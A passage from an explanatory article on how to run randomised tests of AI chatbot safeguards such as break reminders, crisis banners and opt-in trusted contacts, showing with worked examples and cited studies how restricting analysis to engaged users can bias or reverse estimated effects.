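where y is the average customer response for a product, and T is 1 for products assigned to the new model and 0 for the others. A product on which the models never disagree has r = 0 and contributes no effect. The average effect over all products is β₂ multiplied by the average r. With sampling, the retailer runs both models on m visits per product and uses the share of disagreements among those visits in place of r.

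Random error in the sampled r pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Das and colleagues prove that the shortfall is less than β₂/(m − 1), so it shrinks as the sample grows. In their simulation of 2,000 products, it became very small once m passed 20. They also applied the method to 37 real experiments, which tested 92 changes over five months, with between 10 and 70 sampled visits per product. The average standard error fell by 36%, and the number of changes with an effect statistically significant at the 5% level rose from 21 to 31. The 2025 workshop version of *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* reports 38% less variance than CUPED, a common adjustment based on pre-experiment data. That corresponds to a standard error about 21% smaller.

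The evidence that the real estimates were unbiased is weaker. Das and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals from the old and new methods overlapped for 91 of the 92 changes. But wide intervals would overlap even if the new method shrank the effects considerably, and the two estimates differed in sign for 22 of the changes.

Sampling is also a poor fit for safeguards that rarely act. Suppose a classifier fires on a share r of the requests from each user it affects, and never for anyone else. The formulas in the paper then imply that sampling m requests per user recovers, on average, a fraction

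r / (r + (1 − r)/m)

of the true effect. If r is 1%, then 20 requests per user recover only about 17% of it. Recovering 90% takes about 890 requests per user, more than many people send during a test.

A company testing a classifier has cheaper options than the retailer did. The classifier already runs on every request in the safeguard arm, so running it in a control arm of the same size only doubles the cost of running it. If this is still too expensive, the company can log all requests from a random sample of control users. Leaving out the other control users reduces precision but introduces no bias, because the sample is random.

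### Safeguards that users have to switch on

Silent logging works when the safeguard responds to something that users do in both arms, but it can't show whether a user would have accepted an offer they never received. Deng and colleagues focus on experiments in which control users have no access to the treatment, which they call the typical case online. Control users in the health-advice test also lack access to the treatment, but the button is in both arms, so they can still show that they would engage. They usually can't do this when the safeguard is optional.

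Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began adding to ChatGPT in May 2026, is a safeguard of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user names another adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff review the situation before sending any notification, which gives a general reason without quoting the conversation.

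In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that the option was hard to find. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention it. A colleague who opened a new account saw nothing about it either. When she asked in voice mode, where the feature doesn't work, ChatGPT did not recognise it at first. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to a distressed user who is typing. She also reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) had been just as vague about parental controls, reporting "encouraging engagement" from families.

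Suppose OpenAI had offered the setting to a random half of adult users and withheld it from the rest. It could list the users in the first group who enrolled, but it could not tell which users in the second group would have named a contact if offered the setting. Users who would enroll probably differ from those who would not in ways that matter. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe that they burden others, and that those who have never confided in anyone may be more reluctant to sign up. Comparing enrolled users with all controls would therefore compare people willing to involve a friend with a group that includes many who are not.

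OpenAI could narrow the comparison by running the same monitoring in both arms and analysing only the users it flags. This would estimate the effect of offering the setting to people who later show signs of danger, as long as enrolling doesn't change what people are willing to type. But most flagged users might never have enrolled, and their outcomes would dilute the effect by an amount nobody can work out without an adoption figure. If the effect on an enrolled user is the same, a test in which 2% of flagged users enrol needs 100 times as many flagged users as a test in which 20% do.

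### Reddit users who never answered the chatbot

Researchers can ask people whether they want to take part before randomly assigning them to an arm, so that at least that first step is recorded for everyone. Foote, Kumar and colleagues did this in *Taming toxic talk* (2026), which tested whether talking to a chatbot makes people less abusive on Reddit. They worked with the moderators of seven large communities to find users with a removed comment that an automated classifier had also rated as toxic. They invited 7,393 of these users to talk to a chatbot, and 893 (12%) agreed.

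The researchers randomised people only after they had agreed to take part, assigning 340 to the control group and 553 to one of five chatbot conditions. Some of the chatbots told stories about the harm that toxic comments do or appealed to the community's norms. Others, in a gentler second wave, asked people to reflect on online behaviour in general. The result covers only people who agreed to take part, but the absence of the 6,500 who didn't can't make the arms differ, because they dropped out before randomisation.

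Everyone who agreed received a message explaining that the chatbot would write to them if they were chosen. The researchers never messaged the controls again. People assigned to a chatbot received an opening question, such as why they had written the removed comment, and some never answered. Foote and colleagues count 553 conversations, one for each person assigned to a chatbot, including those who never replied. The median conversation had three messages from each side and lasted 21 minutes.

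The chatbots made no significant difference to any outcome compared with the control group, whether the chatbot conditions were analysed separately or together. Foote and colleagues compared people's activity in the four weeks before the comment's removal with the four weeks after it. They measured how much people posted across Reddit and in the community concerned, how toxic their comments were on average and what share were toxic. They also recorded whether moderators removed further comments and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. The conversations had looked more promising. Among people who replied, the share showing some self-reflection rose from 12% in the first wave to 34% in the second, while the share who were hostile fell from 29% to 11%.

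Dropping the people who never replied would cause the same problem as dropping the absentees in COPERS, the trial of a pain course, because nobody asked the controls the opening question. Suppose a fifth of the chatbot group never replied. About 68 of the 340 controls would also have ignored the question, but nobody could identify them. Suppose also that 40% of non-repliers have another comment removed within the month, compared with 25% of repliers, whether or not they hear from a chatbot. After the exclusion, the rate is 25% in the chatbot group and 28% in the control group, so the chatbots appear to prevent removals even though they had no effect.

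The invented figures could be reversed, with the more abusive users being keener to argue. Either way, there is reason to expect users who respond to differ from those who don't. Foote and colleagues found that people with a more toxic record before the experiment were much more likely to have a hostile conversation with the chatbot. Their earlier behaviour may well be related to whether they responded at all, too.

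Keeping the non-repliers would dilute an effect on repliers by only a fifth in this example, which wouldn't hide a large improvement.

### Where engagement begins

Even in the arm that has the feature, the number of engaged users depends on how engagement is defined. Kimberley Goldsmith, a statistician who spoke in the same conference session as Emsley, compared two British trials of apps that teach parents how to handle difficult behaviour. One, SPARKLE, assigned 320 parents to an app and 326 to a control group during the pandemic (full report in Palmer, Beckley-Hoelscher and colleagues, *The Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of a Universal Digital Parenting Intervention*, 2023). The other, OPTIMA, enrolled 352 parents whose children were waiting for a clinical assessment, according to its registry entry (ISRCTN, *OPTIMA*, 2021).

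| Trial | What counts as engagement | Share of the app arm |
|---|---|---|
| SPARKLE and OPTIMA | Downloaded or used the app | About 80–90% |
| SPARKLE | Opened the app within a month | 82% |
| SPARKLE | Viewed at least one of eight parenting topics within a month | 63% |
| SPARKLE | Spent at least 45 seconds on any one topic | 50–60% |
| OPTIMA | Completed the first two of eight modules | About 50% |

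In SPARKLE, defining engagement as spending 45 seconds on a topic, rather than opening the app, would reclassify roughly 70 to 100 of the 320 parents as non-engagers. No obvious threshold separates users from non-users. Over the first month, the median parent in the app arm spent two minutes on the eight topics, while a few heavy users raised the mean to 48 minutes. A strict threshold excludes parents who may have learned something useful in half a minute, while a loose one includes parents who opened the app and closed it again.

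Palmer and colleagues had no usage data for 17 parents in the app arm because of a database problem. Counting them as non-users would raise the share of non-users in the first month from 13% to 18%.

The researchers couldn't apply any of these definitions to the controls, who got the app only after the trial in SPARKLE and only after the 12-month follow-up in OPTIMA. Palmer and colleagues had planned to use principal strata to examine whether the app's effect depended on how much parents used it. That method requires characteristics measured before the trial that predict who will use the app, and the ones they had predicted this too weakly.

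A company testing an assistant faces a similar choice. It could define engagement as pressing the health-advice button, reading the advice to the end or coming back three times. The stricter definitions select people whom the safeguard had more opportunity to help, and the company can log all of these actions in both arms. But the second model may change the advice before the user reads it, and some users may stop reading if the answer is longer or more cautious. To avoid this problem, the company has to define engagement by a step that users reach before the arms diverge, as Wong and colleagues do with the opening of the product page. In the health-advice test, that step is the first press of the button.

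## How a safeguard can change who engages

In the health-advice test, the first press of the button meets the second condition set by Kahan and colleagues, because the arms don't differ until after that press and so the difference can't influence who makes it. Likewise, for other safeguards, a user's first trigger is a safe basis for exclusion if, up to that moment, the arms did not differ in the system's behaviour or in anything the user could notice.

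Until the arms differ, a user would open the same app, read the same replies and type the same messages in either arm. If they would press the button on the ninth day in the safeguard arm, they would also press it on the ninth day in the control arm, so I(1) = I(0). Once the arms differ, the user's behaviour can differ too, and anything they do afterwards may be an effect of the safeguard.

Because a language model's replies vary randomly, a user might get a dull reply if assigned to one arm but, if assigned to the other, a helpful one that leads them to try the health feature. This randomness doesn't depend on the arm, so it adds noise to the comparison without biasing it.

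### How the rule differs from blinding

The timing rule is less strict than blinding in one respect, since users may discover their arm as soon as they have triggered. It is stricter in another because software can affect people before they reach the feature, even if they don't know their arm. In a drug trial, hiding the arm is enough because a drug can't do anything before the first dose. But if the app in the safeguard arm loads the second model at startup, it may open half a second later, and some users may give up without suspecting there is a safeguard.

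Text that users never see can also affect who engages. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives the model for every conversation. If the prompt in the safeguard arm mentions the second model, replies may change throughout the product. Users who ask whether the assistant checks its health advice may then get different answers depending on their arm, before they press the button.

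The rule fails when what users hear about the safeguard from other people depends on their own arm. If the company assigns whole workplaces to one arm, for example, a user whose colleague praises the check probably has it too. The arm then affects whether a user ever presses the button, even though the product looks the same to everyone until the first press. A news report doesn't cause this problem, because it reaches both arms alike. It may attract users who would not otherwise have pressed the button, which changes whom the result describes, but it doesn't make the arms different.

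### Five ways to break the rule

A warning or age check at the entrance turns some people away. According to Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, its chatbot, Pi, shows users a notice in their first chat that they are talking to an AI. If a company showed such a notice to one arm only and then analysed everyone who sent five messages, the users it put off would be missing from that arm alone. The analyst should instead count everyone who opened the chat, since that happens before the notice appears. An age check causes a larger distortion because it is meant to remove a particular group, so fifteen-year-olds, for example, would be missing from the safeguard arm but not from the control arm.

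ChatGPT estimates users' ages in the background and automatically applies extra protections to anyone estimated to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). To test those protections, the company could run the estimate in both arms and include each user from their first estimate below 18. Later estimates would be a less reliable basis for inclusion, because the protections may have changed how teenagers use the product.

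An announcement can instead lead more users to engage. *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis*, which draws on Schultzberg and Ankargren's work at Spotify, gives the example of a change to an item at the bottom of a web page, where the analyst counts only users who scroll down to it. If a banner at the top of the treatment arm's page tells people to scroll down, some who wouldn't otherwise have scrolled will do so, and the analyst will count no matching group in the control arm.

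**Added delay** can also change who engages, though less obviously. In the same example, the new item might make the page load slightly more slowly, so that impatient users leave before they reach the bottom. These users would be missing from the treatment arm but not from the control arm. Schultzberg and Ankargren report that badly designed filters are the most common cause of sample ratio mismatch at Spotify. A sample ratio mismatch occurs when the split of analysed users differs from the planned split by more than chance explains.

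A refusal can send users elsewhere before they reach a trigger later in the conversation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often this happens, using stored conversations with 15 models. Models' replies are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in the two cases, adjusting for the content of the request and for how risky a moderation system rated it. Thirteen samples, each covering one model in one set of conversations, were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. One of those six estimates was positive (8 points, 95% confidence interval −6 to 22), which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the refused request.

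These estimates don't come from an experiment, and someone who abandons one conversation may start another. Still, a 17-point drop would matter a great deal to an mITT analysis. For example, half of users might send a second message without the safeguard, but only a third after a refusal. Restricting the analysis to people who sent two messages would then exclude one in three of the safeguard-arm users who would otherwise have qualified, and none of those in the control arm.

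Changing the model can change whether a classifier fires, because the classifier responds to what users write and the model's replies can affect what they disclose. This is easy to overlook when the classifier is identical in both arms.

The best evidence comes from a test of a persona, not of a safeguard. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Agnes AI, an assistant based in Singapore. In December 2025, the platform randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one, both using the same model. Over 18 days, users with the warm persona had 24% more exchanges with the assistant. After their first session, they also started 49% more sessions with a social or emotional message. A distress classifier would have had more text to examine in the warm group, and probably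 more emotional text, even if those users were no more distressed. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages will flag about 9.6% of people who send ten messages and 11.4% of people who send twelve.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem when they grouped users by opening message, which each user wrote before seeing any reply from the assigned persona. They found no significant difference between the arms in the mix of opening messages. They chose not to group users by the most common kind of message in each user's first session, because the persona could have influenced it.

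### First and later long sessions

In August 2025, ChatGPT began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, trace the idea to research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Some OpenAI employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not add the reminders until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

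A test might show users a reminder after 60 minutes of a session in the safeguard arm and never in the control arm. The sixtieth minute of a user's first long session is a safe trigger for including that user in the analysis, because nobody has seen a reminder before then. The system can record when control users reach that minute without showing them anything. Whatever happens next, including whether the user ever has another long session, may be an effect of the reminder, so it should be counted in the outcome.

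A second long session is not a safe trigger, because the reminder in the first session may have changed the user's habits. In the invented figures below, 1,000 users in each arm have a first long session. Half are heavy users with a wellbeing score of 50, and half are occasional users with a score of 70. The reminder changes nobody's wellbeing, but it stops some occasional users from having another long session.

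| | Control arm | Reminder arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who have a second long session | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Occasional users who have a second long session | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Average wellbeing, everyone with a first long session | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Average wellbeing, only those with a second | 57.5 | 53.3 |

The reminder's only effect was to prevent 200 people from having another long session, but it appears to lower wellbeing by 4.2 points when the comparison includes only users who had a second one. Averaging over all long sessions would be misleading for the same reason, since it gives extra weight to users who keep having them.

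When a company compares two reminder schedules, the trigger has to come before the earlier reminder. In July 2026 OpenAI announced more frequent reminders for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT. If a test compared a first reminder at 60 minutes with one at 30, the safe trigger would be a teenager's first session to reach 30 minutes. Counting only teenagers who reached 60 minutes would exclude those who stopped because of the earlier reminder.

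### Safe triggers for safeguards in use

The table applies the timing rule to four kinds of safeguard that AI companies already use.

| Safeguard | When the arms first differ | Safe trigger | Unsafe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | At the time limit in the first long session | Reaching the limit for the first time | Any later long session |
| Crisis resources shown by a separate classifier | When the classifier first fires | The first firing, which the control arm logs silently | A later firing, or a click on the resources |
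| Opt-in contact | When the offer appears | Reaching the place where the offer appears | Enrolling |
| Retrained model | At the first reply | The first message after assignment | A classifier firing later on |

Crisis resources have a clear trigger when a separate system controls whether they appear. Anthropic runs a classifier that scans Claude.ai conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it fires, a banner directs the user to human support such as helplines. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* describes a similar feature in Google's assistant, Gemini, called "Help is available". If the arms differ only in whether the banner appears, the classifier's first firing is a safe trigger.

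OpenAI, by contrast, trains the model behind ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 helpline in the United States. Because the referral is part of the model's ordinary reply, the company has no separate detection event to log. Testing a change to that training means comparing two models, whose replies may differ starting with the first message.

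When the safeguard is a retrained model, the first message a user sends after assignment is a safe trigger, because it comes before the user sees any difference between the models. But every active user sends one, so this trigger excludes few people. An analyst could instead keep only users whose first message a classifier rates as risky. That comparison would be fair, but it can leave out the people a safeguard is meant to help. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training intended to help the model recognise danger that emerges gradually. The comparison would miss many of the people this update was for, because their first messages gave no sign of danger.

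The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another. The company could test these more precisely by testing them separately. Both arms would use the same model and write the same summaries, but only the safeguard arm's model would read them. The first conversation in which the system would have used a summary would then be a safe trigger.

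**Opt-in contact features**, such as OpenAI's Trusted Contact, can make the arms differ as soon as the company offers them. If the offer appears only on a settings page, the safe trigger is the first visit to that page, which the company can record in the control arm too. If the home screen advertises the feature, the trigger has to be opening the app. The company could instead offer the feature only after automated monitoring first flags a user, which would make the first flag a safe trigger. But this would test a narrower safeguard, because users the monitoring missed would never receive the offer.

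### Did blinding protect the Woebot trial?

Researchers can sometimes blind users to a chatbot's design. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot. The trial randomly assigned 81 adults to a version that used a language model and 79 to one that followed fixed rules. Both versions had the same features. Participants used the app for two weeks, and neither they nor the trial's statistician knew who had which version.

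Because of blinding, participants could learn about their version only by using it, so the version could not have influenced who opened the app for the first time.

If participants had to choose between the two versions, their guesses about which one they had don't show that the blinding later failed. In the generative group, 66% identified their version correctly, compared with 34% of the rules-based group. The other 66% of the rules-based group would have guessed that they had the generative version, the same share as in the generative group.

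Even so, the two groups used the app differently. The generative group averaged 10.7 sessions and 267 exchanges, and the rules-based group averaged 12.7 sessions and 342 exchanges. Campellone and colleagues reported these figures without testing the differences, and the trial was too small to measure them precisely. The published standard deviations give 95% confidence intervals of about 0.1 to 3.9 for the difference in sessions and about 8 to 143 for the difference in exchanges. The version probably affected how much people used the app, so an analysis limited to participants with at least ten sessions would have kept different kinds of people in each arm. Participants did not know which version they had, but that could not prevent this problem because they were still responding to different replies.

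Both versions also ran the same classifier on everything participants typed and offered a list of helplines if it detected an intention to harm themselves or others. The classifier flagged messages from 20 of 81 people in the generative group and 13 of 78 in the rules-based group. The difference of 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance (confidence interval about −5 to 21). But the classifier may have flagged people after the two versions had started to reply differently, so comparing only these 33 people would be unreliable even if the counts had matched.

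The trial compared two whole products, not the same product with and without its guardrails. Campellone and colleagues suggest a later study to measure what each layer of the guardrails contributes.

### What the Safety Nudges counts can support

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied a browser extension that reviews replies from ChatGPT and Claude. By default, the extension sends each exchange to a model from a different company. If that model finds a problem, such as overconfidence or a possibly invented fact, a label appears beneath the reply. The extension reviewed replies silently in the first week of the study and showed the labels in the second. The silent week resembles a control arm with counterfactual logging, but every participant had the weeks in the same order, so the study had no randomised comparison.

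The extension flagged 1,371 of 3,171 replies (43.2%) in the silent week and 1,537 of 3,503 (43.9%) in the visible week. Many flags repeated the same concern over several replies. When Elangovan and colleagues counted each run of similar flags once, the figures were 30.4% and 31.2%. These counts can help in planning a trial because they show how often users would see a warning.

Visible warnings may have affected the trigger even though the rates were similar. Conversations about physical health rose from 21 in the first week to 41 in the second, and the extension flagged more than two-thirds of the replies in such conversations. High-severity flags rose from 75 to 133. Perhaps participants happened to have more health questions that week, or the labels made them more willing to ask. Telling these explanations apart would require a control group over the same two weeks.

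Elangovan and colleagues also examined the first message each participant sent after a flagged reply. Participants asked for sources, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot in 8.7% of these messages when the flag was hidden and 10.8% when it was visible. Among the 40 participants with data from both weeks, the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison leaves out flagged replies without a follow-up message that a language model could classify, which made up 28% of flagged replies in the first week and 31% in the second. If a participant saw a warning, closed the chat and looked up the answer elsewhere, that response would be missing from the data, even though it is what the designers hoped for.

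The study also excluded people at an earlier stage. Of 134 eligible people, only 45 installed the extension correctly and completed both weeks. Forty-four of them agreed that it had made them more aware of possible harms, but this result leaves out anyone who gave up because the warnings were annoying.

A randomised version could show the labels to half the participants and hide them from the rest. The safe trigger for including a participant would be the first reply the extension reviews. Using the first flagged reply would be unsafe because the extension also puts a "No issues detected" label under replies that pass, so the arms differ from the first review. One participant wrote that this label made them trust the information more. The first flagged reply would be a safe trigger if the designers kept the extension invisible until it found a problem.

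### Published tests of safeguards

As of December 2026, no company appears to have published a randomised test of a safeguard in a large deployed assistant. The closest is the persona experiment at Agnes AI, in which Li and colleagues analysed all 9,586 users by assigned arm for their main results.

Kireyev gives two reasons why tests of refusals are rare. A company would have to answer risky requests on purpose, and businesses that build products on another company's model can't change what it refuses. But neither reason applies to break reminders, which ChatGPT didn't have until August 2025. Without data on the new reminders, 9to5Mac's reporter was sceptical about how well they would work.

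Companies have mostly published results from prepared or simulated conversations. OpenAI reported that, in internal evaluations of difficult cases, its May 2026 update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave the research group Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which follows a March 2026 workshop with companies and clinicians, lists how to measure the outcomes that matter as one of the field's unsolved problems.

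Simulated conversations can show whether a model gives the intended reply, and they avoid withholding help from anyone in danger. But a script or another model determines what the simulated user does next. Unless the designers build in realistic reactions, the test can't show whether real people would leave after a refusal, hide their distress from a more cautious model or stop using the feature.

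## How far the estimate can miss: three cases with numbers

A test on real users includes people who leave or hide their distress, but in an mITT analysis their reactions can look like an effect of the safeguard. The resulting bias is p1(m1S − m1A) − p0(m0C − m0A). For each arm, p is the share of engaged users who would engage only in that arm, and the difference in parentheses is their mean outcome minus that of users who would engage in either arm.

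The three cases below are invented. Each has 10,000 users per arm. The outcome is whether a user has a harmful incident anywhere in the product during the test, so a negative difference favours the safeguard. The tables leave out chance variation, so any gap between an mITT result and the true effect on always engagers is bias.

### Case 1: a useless safeguard looks effective

The safeguard is a warning at the entrance to the health feature. It deters 500 high-risk users from entering, but they ask the same questions in the ordinary chat instead and are harmed just as often.

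| Case 1 | Users per arm | Incidents, control arm | Incidents, safeguard arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always engagers | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| Control-only engagers | 500 | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Never engagers | 7,500 | 75 (1%) | 75 (1%) |
| **Engaged users (mITT)** | 2,500 control, 2,000 safeguard | 200 (8%) | 100 (5%) |
| **All users (ITT)** | 10,000 | 275 (2.75%) | 275 (2.75%) |

The warning prevents nothing, yet the mITT analysis shows risk falling from 8% to 5%. Control-only engagers make up a fifth of the engaged users in the control arm, and their risk is 15 points above that of the always engagers:

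bias = 0 − 0.2 × (20 − 5) = −3 points

A significance test would not reveal the error. With this many users, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points, which excludes zero.

The mITT analysis would compare 5% with 8% whatever happened to the 500 people after they turned back, because it never counts them in the safeguard arm. If leaving the feature had cut their risk from 20% to 1%, ITT would compare 1.80% with 2.75% and show a real benefit. If they had gone somewhere worse and their risk had risen to 30%, ITT would compare 3.25% with 2.75% and show real harm.

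The ITT estimate is correct here only because the outcome covers the whole product. If the company counted only incidents inside the health feature, and all the engaged users' incidents happened there, the control arm would have 200 incidents and the safeguard arm 100. Even an ITT analysis would then show the warning halving harm, when the other 100 incidents had just moved to the ordinary chat.

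### Case 2: the same error with equal engagement

In Case 1, the control arm has 500 more engaged users than the safeguard arm, which might make an analyst suspicious. Suppose the warning also leads 500 cautious people to try the feature because they take it as a sign that the company is careful. These people never engaged in Case 1, and their risk stays at 1%.

| Case 2 | Users per arm | Incidents, control arm | Incidents, safeguard arm |
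|---|---|---|---|
| Always engagers | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| Control-only engagers | 500 | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Safeguard-only engagers | 500 | 5 (1%) | 5 (1%) |
| Never engagers | 7,000 | 70 (1%) | 70 (1%) |
| **Engaged users (mITT)** | 2,500 | 200 (8%) | 105 (4.2%) |
| **All users (ITT)** | 10,000 | 275 (2.75%) | 275 (2.75%) |

Each arm now has exactly 2,500 engaged users, but the error has grown:

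bias = 0.2 × (1 − 5) − 0.2 × (20 − 5) = −0.8 − 3 = −3.8 points

The warning has swapped 500 high-risk people for 500 low-risk ones.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove the same point for surveys. A manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants took in what they were shown, and researchers often drop those who fail. In the paper's counterexample, a third of participants would pass only in the treatment arm, a third only in the control arm, and a third in both, so the pass rate is two-thirds in each arm. One of the two groups that would pass in only one arm always scores 1 and everyone else always scores 0, so the treatment has no effect on anyone's score. Dropping those who fail still produces a difference of one half between the arms, on a scale from 0 to 1.

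In the same paper, Aronow and colleagues found this kind of swap in real data. They repeated a survey experiment about using nuclear weapons against a terrorist laboratory and kept the people who failed the check. The failure rates for the two versions of the article were 6.4% and 7.5%. Women made up 24.9% of those who failed after one version and 63.7% after the other.

Engagement was also nearly equal in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026), which tested a recommendation system in an app with quiz questions. The main analysis kept only users who had answered at least 30 questions, or 30.6% of the treatment arm and 28.6% of the control arm. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is not an ITT estimate because users were filtered after assignment. Even with similar percentages, the new and old systems may have kept different kinds of people answering.

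### Case 3: a useful safeguard looks harmful

This time the safeguard is a second model that checks the advice, and users see a notice about it. The notice attracts 500 high-risk people who would otherwise have asked their questions in the ordinary chat. The check works for everyone who engages.

| Case 3 | Users per arm | Incidents, control arm | Incidents, safeguard arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always engagers | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 80 (4%) |
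| Safeguard-only engagers | 500 | 100 (20%) | 75 (15%) |
| Never engagers | 7,500 | 75 (1%) | 75 (1%) |
| **Engaged users (mITT)** | 2,000 control, 2,500 safeguard | 100 (5%) | 155 (6.2%) |
| **All users (ITT)** | 10,000 | 275 (2.75%) | 230 (2.30%) |

The safeguard prevents 45 incidents, and ITT shows the fall. In the mITT analysis, risk appears to rise by 1.2 points, because the bias outweighs the true effect of −1 point on always engagers:

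bias = 0.2 × (15 − 4) − 0 = +2.2 points

The 6.2% is a correct figure for the 2,500 people who would engage if they had the safeguard. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) defines an effect for this group. In Case 3, those 2,500 people would have had 200 incidents without the safeguard, a risk of 8%, so the effect on them is −1.8 percentage points. The mITT analysis instead compares their 6.2% with the 5% risk of a group that leaves out the 500 most vulnerable people.

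With 10,000 users per arm, the apparent harm could still be due to chance, because its confidence interval of about −0.1 to 2.5 points includes zero. If a cautious company repeated the test with 40,000 users per arm, the interval would narrow to about 0.5 to 1.9 points, which would look like solid evidence for withdrawing a safeguard that works.

### When the sign reverses

The mITT estimate has the wrong sign when the bias is opposite in direction to the true effect on always engagers and larger in size. In Case 3 the true effect is −1 point and the gap in risk is 11 points, so the estimate turns positive once safeguard-only engagers exceed one-eleventh of the engaged users in their arm. That takes just over 200 people, or 2% of everyone assigned to the safeguard. At exactly 200, the analysis would compare 5% with 5%, and the safeguard would appear to have no effect. With all 500 safeguard-only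 engagers, the estimate turns positive once their risk with the safeguard exceeds 9%.

The direction of the bias depends on which arm the extra people engage in and whether their risk in that arm is higher or lower than that of the always-engagers.

| Who engages in only one arm | Bias in the incident rate | Possible reversal |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk users, with the safeguard | Upwards | A useful safeguard looks harmful |
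| Low-risk users, with the safeguard | Downwards | A harmful safeguard looks useful |
| High-risk users, without the safeguard | Downwards | A harmful safeguard looks useful |
| Low-risk users, without the safeguard | Upwards | A useful safeguard looks harmful |

With a small change to Case 1, mITT would favour a safeguard that raises overall risk. If the warning also made the advice worse, raising the always engagers' risk from 5% to 7%, the risk under mITT would be 7% with the safeguard and 8% without it. Under ITT, it would be 3.15% with the safeguard and 2.75% without it.

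Small true effects are the easiest to reverse. A company refining a safeguard that already works reasonably well is often looking for an improvement of a fraction of a point, and a very small number of users who would engage in only one arm could hide it.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a real test in which this happened. A team at the web portal MSN increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. Some people had used the longer display so heavily that bot-detection software misclassified them as bots and removed them from the analysis. Their counterparts remained in the control arm, as the high-risk users do in Case 1. After the team fixed the software, the results showed that the change had increased engagement.

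*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which restricting the sample reversed the estimated effect. Participants read a short biography of a Colorado judge, Allison Eid. Half of them also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. But among the 504 people who placed their own politics within one point of hers on a seven-point scale, the same information appeared to raise support by 0.257 points.

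The endorsement made Eid seem more conservative, which changed who felt close to her. The people who felt close to her were mostly moderates in the control group, but noticeably further right in the endorsement group. Some of the reversal may be genuine, since conservatives could well have welcomed Trump's approval. But the comparison can't separate their reaction to the endorsement from the views they already held.

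Sometimes the data can't show whether the effect is positive or negative. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) reanalysed a study in which election officials received emails signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. They answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. Replies to Latino names were friendly 3.5 percentage points less often. But without assumptions about which officials would have answered both kinds of email, the effect on friendliness among those officials could be anywhere from −66 to +65 points.

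### Why safeguards for high-risk users are exposed

The error grows with the share of one-arm engagers and with the gap between their risk and that of always engagers. Aronow and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the treatment had no effect.

A safeguard aimed at high-risk users tends to produce both one-arm engagers and a wide gap in risk. Warnings, age checks and refusals are meant to affect some people much more than others, so the people whose engagement changes are likely to have unusual risks. They may also respond differently once they engage. Foote and colleagues suspect that their Reddit chatbots worked best with users who were already unlikely to post abuse.

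The fourfold difference in risk in Case 1 is plausible. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated the safety of replies in real conversations from four countries. Between 39.8% and 47.7% of conversations about medical conditions and care fell into the high-risk band, compared with 7.9% to 11.9% of those asking for general health information. These are rates of unsafe advice, not injury, but a warning that deterred people with a diagnosis and not those who were just curious would change the mix of users considerably.

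With rarer dangers, the gap in risk between users can be so wide that the estimate is distorted even if only a tiny share of them would engage in one arm but not the other. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a control arm has 200,000 engaged users and the same share, 300 people, are at high risk. If a third of these 300 have a harmful incident and everyone else has another 100 incidents between them, there are 200 incidents in total, an overall rate of 0.100%.

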